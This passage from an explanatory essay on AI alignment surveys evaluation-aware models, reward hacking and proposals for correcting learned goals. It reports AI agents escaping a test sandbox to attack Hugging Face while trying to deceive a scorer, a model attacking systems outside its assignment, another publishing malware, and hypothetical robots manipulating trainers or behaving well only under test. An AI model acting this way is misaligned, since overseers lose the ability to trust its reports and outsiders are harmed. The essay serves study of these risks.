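The cues above happened to match the training data. A model could also behave differently because something in its input indicates that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro's theorem, described earlier, implies that no finite set of behavioral tests can rule this out if the possible hypotheses include one in which the model behaves well only when that signal is present.

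In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, a simulated agent crosses a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in every test but in only half of the situations the agent meets later. One version of the agent is always careful, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are no guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In later use, the careful version failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

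The amount by which behavior can change depends on how well the signal separates tests from real use. If the guardrails are the only difference, the second agent can behave differently only in the half of later situations that lack them, so its failure rate can rise by at most about 50 percentage points. Santos-Grueiro gives a general limit:

largest difference in the probability of any behavior ≤ √(2 × I)

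Here I is the amount of information, in natural units (nats), that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test. Suppose tests and real conversations are equally common, and the only difference between them is a cue that appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real conversations. Then I is about 0.005, and the limit is 10 percentage points. A model therefore has less room to behave differently in tests that look more like real use.

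Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to output "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described deployment. With the exact wording used in training, the model chose the right label every time. With reworded instructions, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). In about two-thirds of cases, it didn't produce a valid label. Of the 1,440 reworded instructions that described deployment, it answered only one correctly. The model had mostly learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the general idea of a test.

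Santos-Grueiro argues that because this model was so easy to train, we can't rely on inductive bias to prevent such behavior. But the training examples explicitly taught both responses. The fish recipes are better evidence that a model can learn such a rule without being taught it directly, since nobody trained GPT-4o to give bad advice about boredom on fishing trips. Even in that experiment, though, the researchers deliberately included the poison in the training data.

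### Agents that tried to fool a scorer

A more capable model may be able to recognize a test and also work out how it is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

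Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents had tasks impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for a general method of getting a passing score. Their written reasoning suggests that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers.

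This expectation was wrong. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which draws on OpenAI's report, the scorer made no such check, and the agents' efforts to deceive it didn't improve their scores. The agents were responding to their own idea of how the feedback worked, which came partly from reading a paper about the test.

The attack is therefore consistent with the wireheading hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. The investigators found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that other agents could learn from the result, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do. A researcher suggested to the investigators that earlier training to collaborate might explain this behavior. The agents might have been pursuing scores, trying to complete an assigned task by any available means, or helping other agents, and different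 agents might have had different motives.

The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behavior. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, because there was too much material for people to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

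In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test, and calls reward hacking a common problem in training and evaluation. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors later analyzed the incentives. They found that an agent got the same failing grade whether it admitted it couldn't solve a task or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October 2026 Fortune article.

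Under such a rule, an agent that aims for a high score and can't solve its task risks nothing by cheating. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, admitting failure earns 0, while cheating with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average. If being caught scored −1 instead, cheating would beat admitting failure only if it succeeded more than half the time. Knox thinks the grading was probably one cause of the behavior. But a grade can influence an agent during a test only if the agent already acts to get good grades, so this explanation still depends on what the models had learned before.

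The same article describes a test in which Anthropic researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks. The model became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This supports the idea that rewarding shortcuts can lead to wider rule-breaking, although the researchers had again chosen tasks with loopholes. It doesn't establish that the same process caused the attack on Hugging Face.

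SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package during an evaluation, and that the package ran on 15 real systems. The model might have treated the public internet as part of the exercise, or it might have been willing to harm outsiders to complete its task. Either could have led it to publish the package. Repeating the exercise while clearly stating that the outside systems were real could help distinguish between these explanations, if the model believed the statement.

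## Would feedback on the learner's reasoning close the gap?

A trainer could look at how the office robot chose an action as well as what the action achieved. Suppose she opens its planning software after a round with crumbs on a bare floor and finds the line "vacuum, because the camera will then report no dirt". The robot scored 1 and the floor is clean, but she can mark that line as a bad reason. She would not have marked "vacuum, because there are crumbs on the floor". Her feedback therefore separates two rules that had earned the same score in every round on a bare floor.

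Process-level feedback is feedback on how a system reaches its answers. Demski proposed it in *Learning Normativity* (2020), the research agenda that opens his series and predates his post on complete feedback by four years. He suggested that a trainer could point out examples of good and bad reasoning. For instance, she could discourage any model that traces the reward to the button she presses, and favor models in which manipulating her can corrupt her feedback.

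The agenda assumes that people will get some of this feedback wrong, so a trainer's mark can count as evidence of a certain strength instead of as a fact. If she is fairly sure that a line of reasoning is manipulative, her mark might multiply the odds that it is manipulative by 9, and later evidence could outweigh the mark. Demski also wants the system to learn what people mean by their feedback. Someone who calls an answer "weird" may mean it is unusual or bad, and a person's feedback may get worse just before lunch.

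### Deleting one hypothesis at a time

Process-level feedback looks easy to give to a Bayesian learner. The trainer finds a bad hypothesis, sets its weight to zero and rescales the other weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose that two related programs have weights of 0.2 each and the others total 0.6. When the trainer deletes the first program, the learner divides the remaining weights by their sum, 0.8. The second program's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.25, and the others' total rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the two related programs share the code that made the first one dangerous, the trainer has given more influence to another program that uses it.

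The same thing happens under the universal prior. Many programs share a beginning, which can define a programming language for the rest of the program, so one bad beginning may produce a large family of bad programs. Deleting one member of the family raises the weight of each surviving member rather than lowering it. The family's total weight does fall, from 0.4 to 0.25 in the example, but only because the family has lost a member.

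The trainer would therefore have to find every bad hypothesis herself. In the office robot example, with ten situations unscored, nearly ten million other rules fit the feedback as well as the intended one.

To learn something general from a deletion, the learner needs hypotheses about which hypotheses are bad. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to "every program in this family is bad" and a 90% chance to "each program has its own 1% chance of being bad". Before any feedback, the related program has an 11% chance of being bad. Once the trainer marks the first program as bad, the chance that the whole family is bad rises to about 92%, and so does the chance that the related program is bad. If the learner reduces the related program's weight accordingly and treats the programs outside the family as sound, that weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 instead of rising to 0.25.

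### Who corrects the overseer?

This solution has two levels, one for programs that predict the data and another for rules that judge the programs. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up to the agenda, Demski rejects the arrangement because the trainer can't give process-level feedback about the second level. The trainer labels which programs are bad, but a rule can match all those labels and still be bad. One such rule is "programs in this family are bad, except those that wait until the caretaker retires". Demski sees no reason to expect fewer bad hypotheses among the rules than among the programs. A third level to judge the rules would have the same problem.

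He therefore asks for whole-process feedback, in which the trainer can correct every part of the system that adapts its behavior, including the part that handles her corrections. A single level that accepts feedback about itself would replace layers of overseers. Lessons should also carry over between parts. For example, the signs of a hidden optimizer may be similar in a program that plans cleaning rounds and in one that judges such programs.

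It isn't clear how to formalize this mathematically. A hypothesis would describe both the office and which hypotheses deserve trust, possibly including itself. Suppose hypothesis A implies that B is unreliable, while B implies that A is reliable. Evidence for A then makes B less credible, which removes some of A's support. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only according to how well each predicted it, so Demski suspects that these side effects would violate the rule.

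One reader thought a few people working part-time could probably solve the problem within a few years. Their system might log its thoughts and have a component that reads the log and modifies the system, sometimes including the component itself. The reader conceded that the component might remove its own ability to make further good changes. Demski agreed that the problem might not take years, but said that adding another level wouldn't solve it.

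Demski's own attempts use quantilizers. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best few percent of a fairly safe set of options, instead of taking the best one. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the options are systems that answer questions, and the chosen systems supply both the options and the scoring rule for the next round. People start the process by labeling systems as acceptable or bad after reading their code, and by labeling bad steps as the systems run. In an earlier version, people judged the first systems only by their later consequences, so a bad system could have put subtle faults into its successors and disappeared before anyone looked for it.

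Repeating the procedure weakens its safety guarantee. If one option in a million is catastrophic and the quantilizer chooses from the best 1%, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. If the next round starts from the result and again chooses from the best 1%, the limit becomes 1 in 100. After a third round the limit is 1, so the guarantee is gone. Later rounds might get better at recognizing catastrophes, but Demski couldn't show that they would improve fast enough. He began to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point.

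Jérémy, with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, reviewed the agenda and raised a more general problem. A single level that judges itself ends the series of overseers, but its conclusions depend heavily on its prior, and different self-examining systems may never agree. The reviewers also point out that the agenda doesn't define "feedback" or "process". Demski accepts that the starting point matters. A system that begins with bad aims could interpret every correction to suit those aims, so it has to start out benign.

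### A market that the trainer can join

For complete feedback, Demski turned to a theory that already allows beliefs about beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 90 cents represents a probability of 90%. A slow process publishes theorems that settle some of the statements.

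Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. For example, a trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. These trades cost it $2.47 overall. Once the process proves that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4. The trader is ahead by 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and by $1.53 if it is false.

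A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could lose but none to what it could gain. Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Once the proof appeared, a trader that bought one share a day would make 50 cents on each, so its total gain would grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit if the trader's computing time grows only polynomially from day to day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices. They also prove that the prices come to reflect many patterns in mathematics well before the proofs arrive, since a trader could otherwise profit from those patterns. But they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses computing power inefficiently and its guarantees mostly concern the long run.

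Each trader is roughly a hypothesis, and its money is roughly the hypothesis's weight. In the original version, the only feedback is the list of theorems. This is true-or-false feedback, so a trader with goals of its own could grow rich on accurate bets and use its influence later. Demski proposes letting the trainer insert any trader she likes.

Suppose the office robot contains such a market, with statements of the form "the trainer wants this plan", and carries out the plan with the highest price. One trader follows the human-manipulation hypothesis and buys shares in any plan that will win approval. It made money in training, when cleaning the floor won approval. Now it orders 100 shares, at 40 cents each, in the plan to write "floor clean" on the caretaker's screen.

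The trainer can insert a second trader that works out what the first will order and sells the same number of shares. The two orders cancel, so the first trader no longer affects the price. If the trainer later marks the plan as bad, the shares are worth nothing. The first trader loses its $40, and the second keeps the $40 it received. With ordinary rewards, the trainer can't do anything equivalent. She can settle the claim "the score this round was 1", but she can't use the channel to give feedback on the trader that predicted it.

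An opposing trader like this has the same limitation as deletion, because a near copy of the first trader could place the same order unopposed. The trainer could write a trader that opposes any program whose orders depend only on expected approval, but would need a way to recognize such programs. Demski mentions two more direct possibilities, letting the trainer change the traders' weights and letting traders bet on one another's weights. If traders could bet on weights, one that had learned to recognize manipulative traders would make money each time the trainer confirmed its judgement. Other traders could bet against it too, so it wouldn't become an overseer that nobody could correct.

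Demski hasn't written out the mathematics, and the example leaves some important choices open, including how much money to give the trainer's trader. In a later post, Demski suggests thinking of evidence as a trader with unlimited money. This works for the process that publishes theorems, because that process never reverses a verdict and only moves money from traders who bet against the verdict to traders who bet on it.

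Trainers change their minds. Suppose a trainer buys shares in a plan at $1 on Monday, decides on Thursday that the plan is bad, and sells them at $0. If she has unlimited money, a trader who foresaw this could sell her any number of shares on Monday and buy them back for nothing. If her money is limited, she can run out, and her trader will lose influence even if it was right. Demski considers it an unsolved question which traders can safely have unlimited money.

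### Which feedback should count?

The second trader lost nothing in the example because the trainer marked the plan as bad. If the message on the screen had fooled her into marking it as good, each share would have paid $1, so the manipulative trader would have gained $60 and the trader she had inserted to oppose it would have lost $60. Her corrections are useful only if the system can distinguish them from feedback it obtained by misleading her.

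Demski calls this distinction legitimacy. The system should accept all the feedback it has already received, but it doesn't have to trust all the feedback it expects to receive. Trainers should teach it not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating people. It would then have no reason to persuade the trainer that rugs are hygienic, because her approval afterward wouldn't count in favor of dragging a rug over the stain.

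Expected feedback can affect a robot's behavior even without manipulation. If the robot predicts that the trainer will soon tell it that standing still is best, it will stand still at once. Demski's solution is for the trainer to plan more precise feedback, such as "stand still from now until I tell you otherwise". Predicting that instruction gives the robot no reason to stop early.

A manipulative trader that starts with enough money can also protect itself by buying statements that lead the system to manipulate the trainer into rewarding those purchases. Demski counts such a trader as a hidden optimizer, which the trainer has to find and oppose. He thinks the situation is still better than in reinforcement learning, where every hypothesis gains from more reward, because with complete feedback different hypotheses compete for different kinds of approval.

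Demski leaves two technical questions open. The first is what a theory of learning could guarantee for such a system. Existing guarantees for the universal prior limit the learner's errors about what it will observe, but they don't cover how well it learns from feedback on hypotheses. A guarantee for complete feedback might be, for example, that after the trainer has marked enough manipulative plans, the system will make only a limited number of further mistakes about which plans are manipulative. Demski thinks a modified version of the condition that defines a logical inductor would work, but he hasn't shown this.

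The other question is whether a system can avoid two bad incentives at once. If it believes that some future feedback will be illegitimate, it has an incentive to modify itself to ignore that feedback. This would be very bad if the system's belief were wrong. For example, the trainer might tell the robot to stop using rugs, and the robot might wrongly conclude that a carpet-cleaning company had misled her. But if the system can never dismiss feedback as illegitimate, it has an incentive to manipulate people.

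*Recursive Quantilizers II* suggests a compromise. The first round takes people's feedback literally, so they can always rule out a system at that stage. Later rounds can reinterpret the feedback based on what people probably meant. Demski admits that this may fail in the practical version, where people add feedback while the process is running. A partly trained system could begin to ignore feedback on exactly the important matters where it is sure people are mistaken.

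### Will further training undo the correction?

Byrnes doubts that such corrections would last. If training keeps changing a system to reduce some measure of error, and the trainer makes an edit that increases that error, training may work around the edit. He has in mind a system that forms its beliefs by learning to predict the world, and a trainer who tries to make it believe something false.

For example, the camera's ten mistakes helped put the wireheading hypothesis 81 bits ahead of the simple intended hypothesis after 1,000 scores. If the trainer reduced the odds of the wireheading hypothesis by 200 bits and the camera kept making mistakes at the same rate, later scores would cancel her edit after about 2,500 rounds. Deleting the hypothesis from a Bayesian learner would stop it from returning, but similar hypotheses could take its place. A neural network keeps no list of deleted rules,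 so further training could produce the same rule again.

The objection is much weaker when two hypotheses predict equally well, as they do once the intended one allows for the camera's blind spots. If the trainer favors the intended one, her edit will last because it causes no errors in predicting later scores. She should therefore leave the robot's model of the camera alone and correct only what it treats as the goal. Byrnes accepts a similar case, in which feedback is used only to choose between self-fulfilling predictions.

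He also finds it odd to base corrigibility on a theory of beliefs, because he thinks corrigibility is about what a system wants. To him, editing a system's expectation about its own actions is more like changing a habit than changing a desire. Demski replies that the market can also price quantities that represent how desirable something is, but he doesn't claim that logical induction contains a theory of desire. A designer would have to connect those prices to the system's actions, as in the office example, where the robot carries out the highest-priced plan.

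### Can people judge reasoning?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the agenda for the Alignment Newsletter, doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels of abstraction. People who think about general principles often miss considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. For example, a trainer might approve the rule "trust feedback from anyone who has inspected the whole room". She might see the problem only when she meets a caretaker who has inspected the whole room but has been talked into liking rugs by the robot.

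Shah also thinks the agenda may ask for more than safety requires. If a system has learned a reasonable idea of being helpful or open to correction, its trainers may not need to correct it at every level. In other areas of preference learning, simply treating feedback as uncertain has often helped. He finds Demski's aim of building a system that does as well as people could specify, given the limits of their own reasoning, more attainable.

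Even at the lowest level, people can't read a large network's reasoning the way they might read a line of planning software. *Learning Normativity* acknowledges that its approach needs powerful tools for seeing what a network computes. The system would also have to generalize from simple examples people can label to difficult ones they can't understand. Another obstacle is that evaluating a hypothesis may require running it. A malicious hypothesis could then attack the computer, however little weight the system gives it.

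A commenter on the agenda proposed that the person giving feedback use an earlier version of the same model as an assistant. This might let her judge reasoning she couldn't follow alone. But if the earlier version already had a bad aim, it could lead her to overlook the same aim in its successor.

### Is complete feedback necessary?

Demski calls complete feedback necessary for safety but not sufficient. The claim of necessity is hard to defend without qualification.

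Partial feedback is sometimes enough. Scores alone would eliminate every wrong rule for an office robot that could only vacuum, mop and scrub. The ambiguity that potential shaping leaves is harmless. The CoinRun agent that trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of each level also turned out well, but that depended on inductive bias, which is a poor basis for a guarantee.

The claim is stronger if the class of hypotheses is rich and the trainer wants the feedback itself to eliminate every undesired one. For every harmful difference between hypotheses, some possible feedback must then count against the bad one. This still doesn't require an interface that can correct everything. The trainer of the office robot might only need to correct whether it makes choices based on the amount of dirt on the floor or the amount in the picture. The best argument for a complete interface is that she may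 not know in advance which differences will matter.

A complete interface also leaves many hypotheses in place at any given time, because a finite number of corrections can be extended to new cases in different ways, including different ideas of what makes feedback legitimate. The trainer could eliminate any of these hypotheses if she recognized it before it did harm, whereas with partial feedback there would be some she could never eliminate. A hypothesis that produces good behavior until nobody can correct the learner would still be dangerous if its reasoning looked acceptable to her.

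### Scoring steps and internal activity

Developers can't insert traders into a neural network, but they can give feedback on more than its final answer. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24. It could write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which add up to 408. It could also write that 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, which add up to 408 too because the two mistakes cancel. A trainer who scores only the answer rewards both solutions, while one who scores each step rewards only the first. Feedback on each step can also make learning much faster, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a hidden chain of reasoning steps.

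But written steps are also outputs. A network may compute its answer one way and write a different derivation that looks sound. A trainer who sees only the text can't distinguish this network from one that used the steps it wrote. For the same reason, penalizing visible reasoning can hide a fault without removing it. A robot that stops writing "the camera can't see under the rug" avoids the penalty even if it still chooses the rug for that reason.

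Some feedback applies to quantities inside the model that are usually latent. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (Williams, 2026) rewards the "thought trajectories" of looped language models, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The paper reports better reasoning, but better reasoning would also help a system with a bad aim.

To correct a network's aims, a trainer would need a signal that reveals them, perhaps from a probe of its internal activity. But Wen and colleagues' probe did no better than chance on models that ordinary RLHF had made misleading.

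Training a network against a probe creates a further difficulty. Suppose a probe detects when the office robot bases a choice on what the camera will show, and the trainer subtracts points each time. The robot could avoid the penalty by basing its choices on the dirt itself, or by computing the same forecast in a form the probe doesn't detect. Both changes earn the same score on a bare floor, so inductive bias again decides which one the network learns. The probe is also the kind of overseer Demski warned about, because the training corrects the network but not the probe. The trainer could retrain the probe on cases it had missed, but she would need some other way to find them.

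## What can be done while feedback stays partial?

Complete feedback would require correcting a network's hypotheses directly, which most trainers can't do. But they can still respond to the hypotheses their feedback doesn't rule out. They can look for cases where those hypotheses disagree and collect feedback there, or keep them all and block any action that would be bad if a plausible one were true. They can also change what training reinforces, bring in a better-informed judge, or test against a wider range of goals.

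### Finding the cases where hypotheses disagree

One correct label for a stain with a rug beside it would distinguish a robot that removes dirt from one that hides it. But the trainer has to know to label that case, and ordinary training doesn't help her identify it because it returns only a single rule.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several rules at once. In one experiment, every water bird in the labeled photographs had water behind it and every land bird had land, so both the bird and the background predicted every label. The network had two output layers, called heads, which shared the rest of the network. Both heads learned to give the right labels. Training also pushed their answers toward statistical independence on a second, unlabeled set of photographs, which included water birds on land and land birds on water. Rewarding disagreement would not have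 been enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the other could still be using the background.

The researchers then labeled the 16 photographs on which the heads differed most and kept the head that got more of them right. Its accuracy was 82.4% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two networks trained separately, without being pushed toward independence, reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose between those two networks raised the figure only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background.

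Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual. The method also needs unlabeled photographs in which bird and background don't always match, and one of the heads has to learn the right rule. On a dataset of faces, the method reached only 55.0% accuracy for the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1% when researchers used group labels to tune its settings, and 40.6% without those labels.

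Two heads are too few if the data fit many rules. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) made images from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to predict the label. Ordinary training produced a network that used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It was almost always right when the digit determined the label and no better than guessing when another tile did, so its accuracy averaged 62.5% across the four tiles.

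Their method trains several networks and penalizes pairs that respond to the same changes in an image. With this penalty alone, many of the networks relied on just a pixel or two, so the researchers added a second penalty that favors features found in natural images. After they combined the best networks, average accuracy rose to 85.4%, close to the 85.5% they got by training on the test conditions.

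That figure assumes someone can pick the best networks for each test. When Teney and colleagues applied the method to tumor images, the best network for one set of hospitals was usually not the best for another. Labeling 1% of the new images (fewer than 1,000) would have been enough to rank the networks almost perfectly. Accuracy on images from familiar hospitals was little help in choosing between them.

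Training a single network and having it flag the cases it is unsure about would take less compute, but a network that has learned a shortcut can be confident and wrong. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, point out that a classifier that relies on the background will be sure that a water bird on land is a land bird, so the photograph won't be flagged for labelling. They instead average the network's uncertainty over all the photographs from one source, such as a camera or a country, and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. They report that this improves accuracy on the worst-performing group. The method depends on some sources having a different mix of birds and backgrounds, so it won't help much if, for example, the only sources are Portugal and Spain, which may have similar birds in similar places.

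Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found a similar problem in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. They let this agent hand over control, one move at a time, to a second agent trained with coins in random places. Handing over when the first agent was unsure of its next move helped, but it was mostly unsure at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Handing over at random moments worked better, and did about as well as a more elaborate method based on detecting unusual observations.

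To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained a separate program on the test levels to decide when to hand over. Given the screen image, the program handed over 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Given the first agent's internal features instead, it handed over more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and seemed to respond to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. An agent that only had to move right could ignore the coin, so its uncertainty couldn't indicate that the coin might matter.

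In a simulator, a program can search for informative cases automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by training agents on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best achievable reward. It assumes that the trainer can stage levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is reliable on those levels. The office camera fails the second condition because it gives dragging a rug over a stain a score of 1, the highest possible. The shortfall is then 0, so the search would not favor that case.

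A robot can also ask its trainer in words about her aims. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot compares how much each feature of a task varies across a person's demonstrations with how much it would vary if she cared about it and if she didn't. If the comparison doesn't make clear whether she cares, the robot describes the feature and asks her. For example, if someone only demonstrated cleaning in an empty building, the robot couldn't tell whether noise matters. But the robot can only ask about features it already represents.

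All these methods need someone who can give the right answer once the case has turned up. In the diamond vault, training both an honest reporter and a human simulator might show that they disagree about a hacked camera, but the judge wouldn't know which answer to mark as correct. She could still treat the disagreement as a warning and refuse to let the system act.

### Acting with caution

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm may be too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members' theories all fit the data, when only one of them is right. The committee's average estimate of harm could be far too low if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one, but relying on it would let the least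 plausible theory veto anything. They therefore use the estimate from whichever theory has the largest value of

probability of the theory × probability of harm under that theory

Suppose the office robot is considering a new solvent:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solvent is harmless | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It damages some floors | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
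| It always gives off toxic fumes | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The average probability of harm is about 5.6%, so a guardrail that used the average with a 10% limit would allow the solvent. The second theory has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 50%, and a guardrail that used this estimate with the same limit would block the solvent.

If the true theory is also the most probable one, the cautious estimate can't be too low, because another theory could have a larger product only by predicting more harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory becomes the most probable after enough independent observations, as long as it is among the theories considered and starts with a probability above zero. Before then, the estimate may be too low, as it would be in the example if the solvent gave off toxic fumes.

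The proof also assumes that no two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, and the guardrail can fail if two are. Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 0.1 and predicts an 80% chance of harm, while an equivalent theory starts with a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 10% chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm gives 0.08 for the true theory and 0.09 for the other. The guardrail uses the estimate from the theory with the larger product, and no amount of data can change the two theories' relative probability, so it will keep using the 10% estimate.

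The guardrail also needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the problem of obtaining it to future work. They also describe how an agent might seek out situations where harm occurs but the system doesn't record it. Scientist AI, a predictor without goals proposed in 2025, could serve as a similar guardrail for systems with goals. It would face the same difficulty if its data supported harmful and harmless theories equally well.

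*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers a set of plausible models of the world. The agent ranks its models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

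For example, suppose mopping is worth 0.6 under every model. The solvent is worth 0.9 under two models (with probabilities of 80% and 12%) and 0.05 under a third (8%). If β is 0.9, the agent needs to consider only the first two models, which have a combined probability of 92%, so it uses the solvent. If β is 0.95, it has to include the third, so the solvent's worst case falls to 0.05 and the agent mops.

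Such an agent would seldom try anything new on its own, so it can hand its turn to a mentor, who might be a person or a program known to be safe. It does this when it estimates that the mentor's reward could exceed its own worst-case reward by a large enough margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will eventually do at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it handing over a turn falls toward zero.

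They also prove that for any event in a chosen class of complexity, designers can set β so that the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, however long the agent runs. The designers don't need to be able to define the event formally.

This is possible partly because of twin hypotheses. Suppose one model matches the true one until someone drags a rug over a stain, then predicts zero reward forever. Feedback can't lower its odds before that happens. If these are the only two models and the true one starts out a thousand times as probable, an agent with a β of 0.9995 always has to include both. A hypothesis that feedback can't eliminate is usually a danger, but this one leads the agent to avoid dragging the rug.

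This protection has major drawbacks. The agent doesn't distinguish harmful new events from useful ones, so with β this high it might leave every new cleaning method to the mentor. It also has no special reason to avoid a harm that has already happened once. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The theorems require the true environment to be among the agent's models, but if the class of models is broad enough to ensure this, the calculations can become intractable. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits.

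### Changing what training reinforces

A trainer who can't eliminate a bad hypothesis may still be able to stop training from reinforcing the behavior that follows from the hypothesis. Inoculation prompting tries to do this with an instruction. Decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and co-authors proposed in 2020, does it by changing which action the trainer rates.

In this example, the office robot can either scrub or send a constant 1 through the score cable, and it does each half the time. The trainer would give a 1 for scrubbing and a 0 for using the cable. If she rates each action as the robot takes it, both receive a 1, because the constant 1 overwrites her 0.

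With decoupled approval, the robot draws two actions independently, performs one and asks her to rate the other. If it performs the scrubbing, it receives her real rating. If it uses the cable, it receives a 1 whichever action she is rating. Scrubbing therefore has an average rating of 1 and using the cable has 0.5, so training favors scrubbing. If the robot already used the cable 90% of the time, the averages would be 1 and 0.9, and training would still favor scrubbing, but more weakly.

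Uesato and co-authors proved that this removes the incentive to tamper for a natural class of corrupted feedback. Their algorithms also worked in simulated three-dimensional environments where tampering was possible. But the corruption must not depend on which action the trainer is rating. If the cable sent a 1 whenever the trainer rated using the cable and a 0 whenever the trainer rated scrubbing, a robot that used the cable 90% of the time would receive average ratings of 0.9 for using the cable and 0.1 for scrubbing.

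The trainer also has to rate actions without seeing their results, and decoupling does not correct her mistakes. If she thinks dragging a rug over a stain is a good way to clean, she will approve of it whichever action the robot performs.

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), a way to prevent harmful plans that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. MONA reinforces each step only according to its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

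Suppose the robot can begin by fetching either a scrubber or a rug. Both lead to a score of 1, but covering the stain is quicker, so ordinary training with a bonus for speed would favor the rug. Under MONA, the final score doesn't affect the reward for the first step. An overseer who sees no reason to fetch a rug might rate that step 0.2 and fetching a scrubber 0.9, so the robot learns to fetch the scrubber. She doesn't need to realize that the rug would hide the stain.

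In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a solution, and earned a reward if the solution passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. MONA avoided this because the solution's success no longer reinforced the choice of tests.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. If the rug is already beside the stain, dragging it over earns a 1 immediately. The method can also miss good plans if the overseer doesn't understand why the early steps are useful.

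### Helping the judge see more

Decoupled approval and MONA depend on someone's judgement, so they can still reward actions that only look right. A human belief model would be meant to correct for what the judge can't see, while debate is meant to show it to her. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and look for flaws in each other's arguments. An argument might contain thousands of claims, but if one system disputes one of them, the judge may only have to judge that claim.

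In an early test of debate, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters chose them, each trying to win the judge over to a different digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change their values, whereas a judge of real arguments often can't be sure that the evidence is unaltered.

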